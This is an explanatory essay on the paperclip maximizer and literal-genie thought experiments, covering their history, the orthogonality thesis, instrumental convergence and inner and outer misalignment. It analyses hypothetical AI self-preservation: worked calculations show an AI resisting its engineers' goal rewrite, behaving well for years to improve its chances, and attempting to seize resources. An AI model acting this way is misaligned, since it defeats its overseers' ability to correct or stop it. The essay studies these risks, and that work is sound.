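# The paperclip maximizer and the literal genie: what the stories were meant to show and how they were later read

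## What are the two stories, and in what ways can they be read?

The paperclip maximizer and the literal genie are the two best-known stories about artificial intelligence that does harm without malice. The paperclip maximizer is an imagined, very capable AI whose only final goal is that as many paperclips as possible exist. The literal genie grants a wish exactly as worded and ruins the person who made it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, began spreading the paperclip story in the early 2000s. The genie story is far older, and in 2007 Yudkowsky wrote a version with a machine in place of the genie. Many people now tell both stories as warnings about machines that take orders too literally. Yudkowsky objects to that reading. Since chatbots began to handle ordinary requests sensibly, the dispute has shifted from what the stories meant to whether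 they still matter.

### The stories as people tell them now

A stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI, one far more able than any person, to maximise the production of paperclips. The AI pursues only this goal and eventually turns all available matter, including living things, into paperclips or the equipment for making them. The Irish writer Mark O'Connell (2026) tells the story this way for newspaper readers in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, adding that he never believed it himself. In *Intelligenza artificiale*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, the AI also works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and concludes that it should stop them from doing so.

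In the genie story, someone makes a wish and gets it. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then his bread, wine and daughter do. Schneier and Raghavan, in their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, treat Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and today's AI agents as examples of a power that grants a wish exactly as worded. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, replaces the genie with an imaginary, mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a specified outcome happen by whatever path physics allows. Its owner, in a wheelchair outside a burning building, wants to save their elderly mother, who is trapped inside, and sets the device to increase the mother's distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

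### Goals, and the arithmetic of paperclips

A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes final goals as the ultimate objectives agents are aiming for. An *instrumental goal* is one the agent pursues only because it helps achieve something else, as a person might want a driving licence in order to take a job. For a machine, "goal" describes what its choices steer towards and need not imply feelings or longing.

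One way to make a final goal exact is to write it as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry he wrote with others, makes the number proportional to the count of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If there are *n* paperclips and the *i*-th lasts *tᵢ* seconds, then up to a constant factor

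U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

The agent cannot be certain what its actions will cause, so it compares them by averaging their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Given a choice between a guaranteed 400 paperclips and an even chance of 1,000 or none, all lasting equally long, it takes the gamble, because the gamble averages 500. The formula has no term for people, so their survival counts only insofar as it changes the number of paperclips. The formula also sets no number of paperclips as enough. An agent that cannot examine every possible action still fits the definition if, between any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, it prefers the one that yields more paperclips.

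A modest target does not obviously fix this. Bostrom considered an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still raise its expected utility slightly by repeatedly checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. If it loses nothing by acquiring extra resources and has no better use for its time, it will keep acquiring them to run more checks.

### Why a clever machine might want paperclips, and why that would be dangerous

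The 32-paperclip agent comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which gave names to two claims that the paperclip story depends on.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence were one axis of a graph and final goals the other, there would be possible minds at nearly every point. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is narrower than wisdom. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly worth doing and would then want to do it. Bostrom answers partly with the philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief, even one about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. He also argues that even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might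 have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts.

He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

Popular versions of the thesis tend to drop its limits. Bostrom allows that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom separately claims that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values, but a reader can accept the thesis and still doubt that claim.

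*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists five:

- survival, since an agent that no longer exists cannot work towards its goal
- keeping its present final goal, since a future self with another goal would work for something else
- greater intelligence
- better technology
- more resources

The second item explains why the maximizer does not change its goal. It would judge any new goal by its current one, and adopting a new goal would mean fewer paperclips. The last item concerns people, who own resources, consist of usable matter, and may interfere. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a wiki entry on an online forum where much of this debate took place, describes an AI that repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds ours. The entry also allows for a takeover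 by a less intelligent machine in a society that has already automated most things.

Convergence has exceptions too. An agent with powerful rivals, or without easy ways to gather resources, may find expansion a waste of effort. It might change its final goal if others would then trust it in a bargain. So the frightening conclusion depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its goal. Bostrom thought this dependence was also a danger, because an AI might cooperate for years while cooperation served its goal best, then turn on people once it expected to do better without them.

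### Understanding a wish without being moved by it

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between understanding a wish and being moved by it, which are easy to confuse. Understanding a wish means knowing what the person wants, including the parts left unsaid, while being moved by it means acting so that the person gets it. A good con artist, for example, understands his victim's hopes in detail, and he is dangerous because he can use that understanding to deceive.

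The paperclip maximizer can be like the con artist. Its utility function doesn't prevent it from learning accurately what people want, and that knowledge would be useful, for instance in predicting when someone will try to switch it off. What it learns about people changes its plans but not its final goal. The Outcome Pump, by contrast, understands nothing, so it cannot misunderstand its owner. It takes no requests in English and has no concept of a mother. Both produce disaster, but knowing what people want would not by itself make the maximizer safe, and it would help with the Pump only if someone could build that knowledge into the setting.

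### Two places where a goal can go wrong

Present-day methods of building AI could produce a paperclip maximizer in at least two ways. Engineers choose a measure of success, let the system attempt a great many examples, and have a program adjust the system towards higher scores, rather than writing most of its behaviour by hand. *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem*, a set of notes that takes its terms from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguishes two tasks. *Outer alignment* means making the training process's target match what people want. *Inner alignment* means making the finished system's target match the training process's target.

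In *outer misalignment*, the goal set for the AI is wrong. In *inner misalignment*, the AI does not acquire the goal that was set. Either can happen without the other. Inner misalignment is usually compared to evolution, as in Wikipedia's *Inner alignment*. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more offspring, but it produced people who often pursue pleasure at the expense of having children. Inner misalignment is also harder to see, because the builders can read the measure they wrote down, but current systems contain no explicit statement of what they are aiming at.

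### Four readings

The paperclip story leaves out how the AI got its goal, or at least its tellers explain this differently. People read the story in at least four ways.

| Reading | Who chose the goal? | What went wrong? | Did the AI misunderstand anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary goal | The story does not depend on it | A very capable mind has a goal that is worthless to people | No. Nobody need have asked it for anything |
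| Design error | The builders, who wanted something good and specified something else | The specification | No. It pursues the goal they gave it, and may know they meant another |
| Failed training | Nobody. The builders chose one goal and the AI came out with another | The step from the chosen goal to the goal the AI acquired | No. It may know exactly what they were after |
| Literal instruction | Whoever gave the order | The AI carried out the words of the order instead of its intent | Usually yes, though some tellers have it understand and not care |

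Suppose that a laboratory wants an AI to cure disease and gets one that makes paperclips.

The *arbitrary-goal reading* depends only on that much of the plot. It doesn't matter whether the machine got its goal through sabotage or chance. The machine is as able as the best medical researcher alive and could cure the diseases if it tried, but it has no inclination to try. Its ability did not give it a better goal. The orthogonality thesis is the general form of this reading.

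In the *design-error reading*, the laboratory makes a mistake in specifying the AI's goal. Suppose its engineers cannot measure cures directly, so they count closed patient files, and the hospital's stock system counts a file as closed whenever a clerk takes a paperclip to fasten it. The AI's score is then in effect a count of paperclips, and the AI raises that count. LessWrong's entry gives another example of outer misalignment, in which an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer does so by instantly vaporizing everyone.

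On the *failed-training reading*, the engineers get the score right. It rises when, and only when, patients recover, and the AI does very well throughout training. But many of the drugs that worked happened to contain a molecule bent like a paperclip, and the AI came to pursue that shape. While it could only propose drugs, nobody could tell that it was pursuing the shape rather than recovery. Given a factory, it makes the shape without regard for patients. This is inner misalignment, and it is why the preferred name on LessWrong's wiki is now *squiggle maximizer*, which stresses that the goal may be something no person would ask for.

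In the *literal-instruction reading*, the laboratory has a working AI that takes orders. A manager preparing the paperwork for a drug trial asks it for as many paperclips as possible, meaning a few boxes by Friday, and the AI melts down the hospital for wire. TecnoAndroid calls the paperclip story a misunderstanding, an order carried out to the letter, and O'Connell's stationery company also gives its AI an instruction. Literal genies belong here almost by definition, although the Outcome Pump fits awkwardly because its owner enters a measurement rather than a sentence.

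LessWrong's entry classifies the story of an AI instructed to make paperclips as outer misalignment, which would group literal instruction with design error. They are worth separating because a design error is in the machine before anyone uses it, so even a user who words a request perfectly gets paperclips. With a literal instruction, the problem arises later, when someone instructs a machine whose final goal may be something like doing as it is told, and better wording might have prevented the disaster. The readings are otherwise compatible, since one author can hold both that arbitrary goals are possible and that failed training is the most likely way to get one.

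### What evidence would count against each reading

Evidence that AI systems nearly always understand what people mean would most weaken the literal-instruction reading, at least in its usual version, where the machine mistakes the literal words for the intent. Assessing the version in which the machine understands the intent but does not care about it would also require evidence of what the system does once it understands.

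The design-error reading is somewhat weaker if a machine can tell outcomes people value from those they don't, because its builders might then use that judgement in place of a clumsy count of patient files. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) suggested asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, but he also warned that its makers must still choose its top-level goal with the greatest care. The machine's understanding would therefore help with this kind of mistake only if its makers found a way to build it into the goal.

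The same evidence barely weakens the failed-training reading, because the AI with the bent molecules may know that the laboratory wants healthy patients. To test this reading, researchers would have to find out which goals training produces, and in particular what a system does once its situation no longer resembles its training.

The arbitrary-goal reading is the hardest to refute because it claims only that a machine with an arbitrary goal is possible. Many examples of helpful machines wouldn't contradict it, though an argument that high intelligence brings decent goals would. But the reading doesn't include an estimate of how likely a machine is to have an arbitrary goal, which someone would need to decide how much to worry about the next AI system.

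## What did the paperclip maximizer mean when it first appeared?

In the earliest known texts about paperclips and AI, nobody asks for any paperclips. These texts are two emails by Yudkowsky, from March 2003 and February 2004, and Bostrom's paper on the ethics of advanced AI, which came out between them. Paperclips in these texts are mostly an example of a pointless goal, which is the arbitrary-goal reading. Bostrom also uses them once to illustrate a mistake by programmers, and soon afterwards he makes a remark about wishes that could easily leave readers with a different story.

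### An email from March 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote about hostile AIs to the extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would carry humanity far beyond its present limits. The discussion page for LessWrong's wiki entry reproduces two sentences of the message. In them, Yudkowsky said hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have more than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems extremely stupid to us only because of our "full moral architectures".

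"Stupid" can describe an agent that is bad at achieving its goals or one whose goals aren't worth achieving. Making endless paperclips seems stupid in the second sense, and only to someone with views about which goals are worthwhile. So Yudkowsky's second sentence is an early, informal version of the orthogonality thesis.

One reader on LessWrong doubted that a full moral architecture exists. Another complained that human values conflict and keep changing, so nobody could ever write down the complete set. That may be a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to give a machine human values, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's remark, which requires only that our contempt for endless paperclips depends on some values the machine lacks.

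Yudkowsky's first description is only two sentences long, too short to show everything he had in mind. It does not mention anyone building the AI or ordering it to make paperclips, and he does not explain how an AI would come to have such a goal. An infinite number of paperclips is also not a workable target, because a thousand and a trillion both fall infinitely short of it. The version in which more paperclips are always better came later.

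### Bostrom's two paperclip passages

Bostrom's 2003 paper is a short survey of what might be unusual about superintelligence and what goals people should give it. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. General wisdom is hard to reconcile with a devotion to paperclips, and by 2012 he was using a narrower notion of intelligence.

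Paperclips first appear in section 2, where Bostrom argues against two habits of thought. One is treating superintelligence as just another tool. He thinks a general superintelligence could make its own plans and would be better described as an "autonomous agent". The other is imagining it with human motives. People rarely make willing slaves, he observes, but a superintelligence could have the highest goal of serving humanity, or one particular person, and feel no urge to rebel. It could equally have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist every attempt to change it.

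Bostrom puts the paperclip maker beside a perfectly contented servant because both follow from the same claim, that artificial minds need not share human motives. Expecting every intelligent machine to resent its masters is therefore the same error as expecting it to see that paperclips are pointless. Neither example is evidence of which kind of machine anyone is likely to build.

Bostrom returns to paperclips in section 5, where he considers whether people should speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. One risk he describes is that its makers fail to give it the goal of philanthropy, meaning goodwill towards people in general. They might deliberately build it to serve a small group. Or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goal system and give it the top goal of making paperclips. It would then turn the whole earth, and then growing portions of space,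 into paperclip factories. A less obvious failure would be for the superintelligence to create a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

This is the design-error reading, or close to it. Unlike in the popular story, none of the people involved wants paperclips. The programmers mean well and were aiming for philanthropy. Bostrom doesn't explain what mistake they made or how it led to paperclips. A reader could imagine that they wrote down the wrong goal or, with a little more effort, that they wrote down the right one and the machine ended up with another. His phrase "designing its goal system" suits the first better, but he didn't need to choose, since he was only warning that a team could fail badly despite good intentions.

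He also refers back to "the earlier example", so he plainly had the same machine in mind in both places. Section 2 is about whether such a mind is possible and section 5 is about how somebody might build it by accident, so it is hard to insist that the original story was about only one of these questions.

Bostrom ends the paper by recommending that people develop superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help with other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He was not using the story to argue that they should stop.

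### Requests and wishes in the same paper

Two other passages bear on whether Bostrom was thinking of a machine that takes its orders too literally, and they point in opposite directions.

In section 3 Bostrom suggests that people need not always spell out a superintelligence's goal in detail, because it could help them work out what they really intend. They could ask it to estimate how they would judge various outcomes if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. He expects this to reduce the danger from clumsy wording and from confusion about what they want. He saw bad wording as a risk, but thought a superintelligence would be unusually good at noticing it, as one would expect of a machine with better social skills than any person. This makes his paperclip maker a poor candidate for a machine that simply misunderstood its instructions.

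The passage assumes a machine that is willing to help, so it offers no protection against a machine whose top goal is already to make paperclips.

The other passage comes at the end of the paragraph about the well-meaning programmers. Bostrom writes that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it. This will remind anyone who knows a genie story of one. But the sentence follows the description of a world that looks desirable and turns out badly, so the "wish" is most naturally read as the choice of a top goal, and the fault lies in what people chose rather than in how they phrased it. The paperclips appear only two sentences earlier, though, so a reader who remembers them and the proverb but forgets the programmers will naturally imagine someone who wished for paperclips.

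Similarly, *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of Bostrom, gives the AI the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, then uses Bostrom's 2003 words to describe what follows. In the 2003 paper, those words come after the programmers' mistake, and there are no factories until the AI starts building them. Bostrom did put the AI in charge of a factory in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so the profile probably combines the two versions.

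### The target and the aim

Yudkowsky's next surviving use of the example is less of a warning than either of Bostrom's. It comes from a discussion on 15 February 2004 on SL4, another mailing list about the future of AI. He and another member, Keith Henson, disagreed about whether a mind spread over enormous distances could avoid conflict between its parts. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, argued that it could learn everything it needed to turn its surroundings into paperclips without such conflict, because "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". If the machine discovers a better iron deposit, it will dig there instead, but its goal will still be to make paperclips.

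Henson was not convinced. He thought that once the machine began to consider the purpose of paperclips, it might start making them from plastic, or switch to report covers because those do the job better. Eventually it might give up on fastening paper altogether and make magnetic storage instead. Yudkowsky argued that none of this would matter to a mind that wants only paperclips, as long as there were paperclips.

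This exchange is the best evidence in the early texts against the literal-instruction reading. Henson's machine treats paperclips as a means of keeping papers in order, then looks for a better means. That would be right if someone had asked for paperclips because they had loose papers, and a machine that took the order too literally would have missed this purpose. Yudkowsky's machine isn't making that mistake, because its goal never had a further purpose.

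Yudkowsky also advised builders that if they want something besides paperclips, they should not build a process that optimises for paperclips. This is closer to Bostrom's warning about design, although Yudkowsky presents it as too obvious to need an argument.

The claim that the machine's goal stays constant depends on how the machine works. Yudkowsky guessed that Henson was imagining an algorithm, "such as reinforcement on neural nets", that does not cleanly separate the machine's model of the world from its scoring of outcomes. In such a machine, the adjustment by which it learns about iron might also change its goal, whereas a clean separation would let new facts update the model and leave the scoring rule untouched. The paperclip maximizer of 2004 was a machine with this separation, so anyone applying the argument to a machine of another design has to show separately that its goal would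 stay fixed.

Henson answered that even cleanly designed copies would have different information. He imagined two friendly AIs, millions of light years apart, each moving a galaxy to soften a collision. They might both dodge the same way, like two people meeting on a pavement. Yudkowsky proposed that each copy keep an identical, simpler "reference mind" and give it only the information both copies would have. The two reference minds would produce the same broad plan, and each copy could use its local knowledge to carry out its own part.

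Yudkowsky was trying to show that distance did not create an insoluble problem for what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for people. He was not writing about a disaster. Paperclips were useful because they gave him a simple, fixed goal whose merits nobody would waste time debating.

### What the maximizer would choose

The early texts contain no calculations, but the definition that Yudkowsky and others later put on a wiki makes the maximizer's utility easy to calculate. It is linear in paperclips, so the billionth paperclip adds as much utility as the first.

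Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI runs a paperclip factory under human supervision. If it keeps running the factory, it will certainly make 10⁹ paperclips. It could instead try to seize the world's mines and power stations, which has a 1% chance of succeeding and would produce 10²⁰ paperclips if it did. If the attempt fails, people shut the AI down and it makes none. All the paperclips last equally long, so only the number matters.

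Stay in the factory: 1 × 10⁹ = 10⁹

Seize resources: (0.01 × 10²⁰) + (0.99 × 0) = 10¹⁸

The agent tries to seize the resources, although it expects a 99% chance of failure, because trying yields a billion times as many paperclips on average as not trying. It would make the same choice at any chance of success above 10⁹ ÷ 10²⁰, or one in a hundred billion. The prize is small by the standards of Bostrom's story, since 10²⁰ paperclips at a gram each would weigh about one sixty-millionth as much as the earth.

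The agent's calculation leaves out what anyone asked for and includes people only as the reason the attempt would probably fail. Each extra percentage point of success is worth another 10¹⁸ paperclips, so the agent has a motive to be patient. It would spend years behaving well in the factory if that raised its chances from 1% to 2%.

Much of the recklessness comes from the linear rule. An agent could instead care about roughly the number of zeros in the total, so that going from ten paperclips to a hundred is worth as much to it as going from a million to ten million. (Its utility would be the base-10 logarithm of one more than the number of paperclips.) The factory is then worth about 9 and the attempted seizure 0.01 × 20, or 0.2, so the agent stays at work. But it would attempt the seizure once its chance of success rose above 45%, since 0.45 × 20 is 9, so its greater caution about risk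 protects people only while they can probably stop it.

Bostrom's phrase "as many paperclips as possible" could describe either of these agents. He didn't need to specify which, because he was imagining a superintelligence so far ahead of everyone else that it might have no rivals, and both agents would seize the resources if they were almost certain to succeed.

### Why it would resist a new goal

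Now suppose the engineers become uneasy after the factory has made 10⁶ paperclips, and they want to rewrite the AI's goal so that it cures diseases instead. If the AI lets them, the total will stay at 10⁶. If it resists, it has a 1% chance of keeping its goal and its factory, which would bring the total to 10⁹. If it resists and fails, the angry engineers will melt down the paperclips.

Accept the new goal: 10⁶

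Resist: (0.01 × 10⁹) + (0.99 × 0) = 10⁷

The AI resists, and would do so at any chance above one in a thousand. It has to decide before the change, while it still wants paperclips, even if, as the engineers might point out, it would afterward be delighted with the cures and not miss the paperclips.

In 2003, Bostrom used friendship to explain why an AI would keep its top goal. Someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because caring about you includes wanting to go on caring. Bostrom's paper presents this mainly as a reassuring argument. An AI that started with a friendly top goal could be relied on not to get rid of it deliberately, for the same reason that a paperclip maximizer is so hard to correct. He recommended building superintelligence with an explicit top goal so that the argument would apply.

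He limited the argument to machines that have a definite goal structure with one clearly identified goal at the top. People have competing drives that change with their circumstances, and may have no top goal at all, so they do sometimes choose to become someone who wants different things. The argument might not hold for a machine with a similar mix of drives.

### Who thought of it first

The earliest dated text is Yudkowsky's email to the extropians list. Bostrom presented his paper more than four months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July 2003. But people write conference papers well before they present them, so Bostrom may have been using the example that spring or earlier. Yudkowsky also mentions paperclips without introducing them, perhaps because his readers already knew the example, or perhaps because they were just the first dull object he thought of.

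Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper, once on whether a confined AI could talk its handlers into releasing it and once on friendliness, but he credits nobody for the paperclip example. This is slight evidence that he did not think of the example as Yudkowsky's, though he may have thought it was too small to need credit.

LessWrong's wiki has credited the paperclip maximizer to three different sources in turn. Its edit history, which also appears on its sister site the Alignment Forum, shows that the entry first credited Bostrom's 2003 paper. An editor changed this to conversations that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in about 2003. The later wording on the Alignment Forum credits Yudkowsky's post to the extropians list. Outside the wiki, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced the maximizer in a 2012 blog post as an example Yudkowsky liked to use, while *The Misfit Prodigy* credits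 Bostrom.

Yudkowsky believes that he wrote about paperclips even earlier, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message. Nobody seems to have found it. The conversations would explain why two people who knew each other's work both used paperclips as an example within a few months, but they are the hardest of the three answers to check. In the surviving texts, Yudkowsky has the first public mention and Bostrom has the first developed version, and either man may have come up with the idea.

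The question of who told the story first has attracted attention partly because Yudkowsky later said he had meant it to be about failed training. Being first would not settle whether it was. Even if his email of March 2003 was the first paperclip text ever written, it contains nothing about how the AI acquired its goal. A LessWrong reader who objected to the new name "squiggle maximizer" argued more generally that a shared origin is only etymology and gives nobody the right to decide what the words mean now.

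### Why paperclips

Neither man explained the choice of paperclips in 2003, beyond Bostrom's remark that the goal was arbitrary. The reasons usually given come from the wiki. They are that nobody was likely to build an AI with this goal, and that the goal carries little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

If the story were about an AI that destroyed the world while trying to win a war, people could blame the war. If the AI were trying to cure cancer, they might weigh the cure against the damage, or decide that the machine had the right idea and went too far. Making paperclips is harmless on a small scale and worthless on a large one, so all the danger has to come from how capable the machine is and how single-mindedly it pursues the goal. Paperclips were also good for jokes, and writers on LessWrong often called the maximizer Clippy, after the animated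 paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office.

But companies make and sell paperclips, so anyone who hears the story can easily imagine a manager who wanted some. Bostrom's later example of counting grains of sand would not have had this drawback, since hardly anyone would wonder who had asked for the count.

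## What were the genie stories meant to show about wishes and machines?

The writers who applied genie stories to machines were concerned with more than instructions being taken literally. Around 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used old tales of magic to write about machines that pursue a score and act too quickly for anyone to stop them. Yudkowsky's 2007 story is about how much a person would have to specify to make a wish safe. In a third story, from 2012, the wisher has fifty years to prepare and may still not know what to ask for.

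### Wiener on speed and literal-minded magic

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) disputes the belief that people can always step in when a machine goes wrong. One of its examples is a checkers program that scored each legal move with a weighted sum of factors such as captured pieces and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games and changed the weights to those that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could clearly beat its programmer, who no longer had a good grasp of what many of its moves were for.

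Wiener thought people could work out what such a machine had done, but perhaps only after it had finished. The sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop, has this problem. Wiener pointed out that the boy might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the right charm. Similarly, a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity could be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

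Wiener's bottle factory, which makes as much as possible of a dull product, predates the earliest known text about AI and paperclips by more than forty years. But the factory does not act against its owner, who could save himself if he had an off switch and a prompt sales report. Wiener worried that a machine might work too fast for people to learn in time that it needed stopping, so being able to stop it would be of little use. He gave the example of patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no sensation of where their limbs are.

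Wiener illustrated literalness with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs about a dried paw that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200. A visitor from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. His second wish brings the son back as a ghost, knocking at the door, and his third sends the ghost away. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure they have given it their real purpose and not "a colorful imitation of it".

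Wiener developed the idea in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion published in 1964. He wrote that magic gives people what they ask for, if it gives them anything, regardless of what they intended or should have asked for. He expected automation to be "similarly literal-minded", particularly when the machines could learn, by which he meant changing their methods to do better by some criterion. If the criterion is victory in a war game, the machine will pursue only victory, and it may win by exterminating its own side unless the programmer has made survival part of the definition of victory.

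In Wiener's example, "literal-minded" means that the war machine strictly follows a scoring rule. Nobody gives it an order in words, so it can't misread one. The example is therefore closer to the design-error reading than to the literal-instruction reading, although Wiener described it in terms of literalness.

Wiener gave two reasons why people might forget to include national survival in the rules of the game, much as the father in "The Monkey's Paw" wished for £200 without mentioning his son's safety. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the people writing the rules would be guessing about the damage. He also suspected that they would guess low, because a war too destructive to fight would leave generals without work and missile companies without customers.

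The old tales fit his theory less well than he suggested. In the story of the fisherman and the jinni, the jinni is malicious and grants no wishes. He has resolved to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman survives by flattering him back into his jar. The monkey's paw does grant wishes, but literal-mindedness only partly explains the harm that follows. A wish for £200 doesn't rule out the son's death, but an inheritance would have satisfied the wording equally well. In Jacobs's story, a holy man enchanted the paw to show the folly of defying fate, so the harm serves his purpose. A machine isn't made to teach that lesson, so its choice of a terrible route needs some other explanation.

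Wiener's remedy was to keep people inside the process, where they could compare each stage with what they wanted and turn back before it was too late. He would have hated to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over. He was less confident about failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a broken pump empties itself instead of exploding. Engineers can design such devices only for dangers they already understand. Wiener thought people had got away with a poor understanding of their own purposes in the past because they had little power to carry them out.

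### The Outcome Pump, step by step

Unlike the monkey's paw story, Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump story explains how a device with no mind, and therefore no malice, can still grant a wish in a terrible way.

Yudkowsky divides genies into three kinds: those to whom a person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. This leaves out the genie that many people imagine, a powerful and dangerous one that careful enough wording would make safe. He is criticizing the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to write wishes without loopholes. Version 1.1 of its wish for immortality asked for a body that healed three standard deviations faster than average and was never ill for more than ten days in a row or fifteen in a year.

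The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine. After events play out, the device may reset time and let them happen again, so its owner experiences only the run that it keeps. The owner sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. For example, if the device always resets after tails, the owner will flip a coin and see heads. If someone asks for an event that is too improbable, the device will break down before the event happens.

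The owner in the wheelchair cannot tell the device to save their mother, because it cannot process English. Instead, they hold up a photograph of her head and shoulders, and the software matches it to her and identifies the rest of her body. The owner then makes a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. They also shout "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck, but the device cannot process the sentence, so it cannot be interpreting the words too literally.

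After the explosion the owner reaches for an Emergency Regret Button on the side of the device, but a burning beam falls and kills them first. Its makers meant the button as a safeguard. The device almost always resets a future in which someone presses the button, so it should avoid anything that would upset the owner enough to press it. But it detects only whether someone has pressed the button, so it treats a future in which the owner dies before pressing it the same as one in which the owner is happy.

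Yudkowsky imagines the owner trying to forbid explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. The mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He next drafts a wish in the style of the Wish Project, which moves her outside the building without exploding it, without crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has an outside, and without waiting for a rescue worker to bring out her body after the fire. The list of exceptions has no obvious end. He compares adding exceptions to teaching a computer arithmetic one sum at a time, entering that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, then that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one.

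Each patch records the result of a judgement but not what produced it. People reject blowing up a burning building with their mother inside because they imagine the explosion, see that she would die, and want her to live, not because they already have a rule against it. An owner relying only on patches would have to imagine every possible future in advance and record a judgement on each.

People are also bad at noticing which outcomes a wish needs to rule out. A human rescuer would never consider the explosion, so "get her out" sounds safer than it is. In Yudkowsky's example from biology, some early biologists thought that if nature favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their own breeding. They had thought only of the solution they would have used themselves. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially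 of young females.

Wishing for the mother to be alive, instead of far from the building, doesn't help much, since her child also wants her to be healthy and not terrified. Being carried off by a giant purple monster would be worse than walking out with a firefighter but much better than burning. The child might accept the death of the family dog to save her, but probably not the death of a stranger, and Yudkowsky asks whether it matters if the stranger is a murderer who dies trying to save her.

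Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality", meaning that none has a shorter description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million random digits usually has to be about as long as the digits themselves. Yudkowsky says the program for all of a person's judgements would be finite but not small. This claim, that what people care about has no short description, is called the complexity of value. The examples make it plausible, but they don't measure how long the description would be.

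Yudkowsky pointed out in a preface he added in 2024 that this claim is about what someone would have to put into the device, and would be true even if a clever machine could predict every human judgement. His safe genie would share all the wisher's criteria for judging outcomes. Nobody would need to make a wish, because the genie would already be trying to get the mother out. It would be safe for the wisher but not necessarily for strangers, since it would share the wisher's indifference to them.

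### How hard the device selects

The explosion depends both on the owner's preference for greater distance and on how strongly the device favours it, which the story never states.

Let *p* be the chance that a certain future happens on a single run, and let *k* be the chance that the device keeps it, which is one minus the chance of a reset. A run ends with the device keeping that future with probability *p* × *k*. After a reset everything starts again with the same chances, so the final odds between any two futures are

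p₁ × k₁ to p₂ × k₂

Yudkowsky's example is a fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails. The odds of ending with tails are 0.5 × 0.99 to 0.5 × 0.01, or 99 to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that on any run firefighters have a 0.01 chance of rescuing the mother and the gas main has a 0.000001 chance of exploding. The explosion moves her farther than a rescue does, so the device is more likely to keep a run in which it happens. The owner can set how much distance raises the chance that a run is kept.

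| Setting | Rescue: p × k | Explosion: p × k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000001 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ | The explosion is 100 times likelier |
| Gentle | 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ | 0.000001 × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁷ | The rescue is about 1,100 times likelier |

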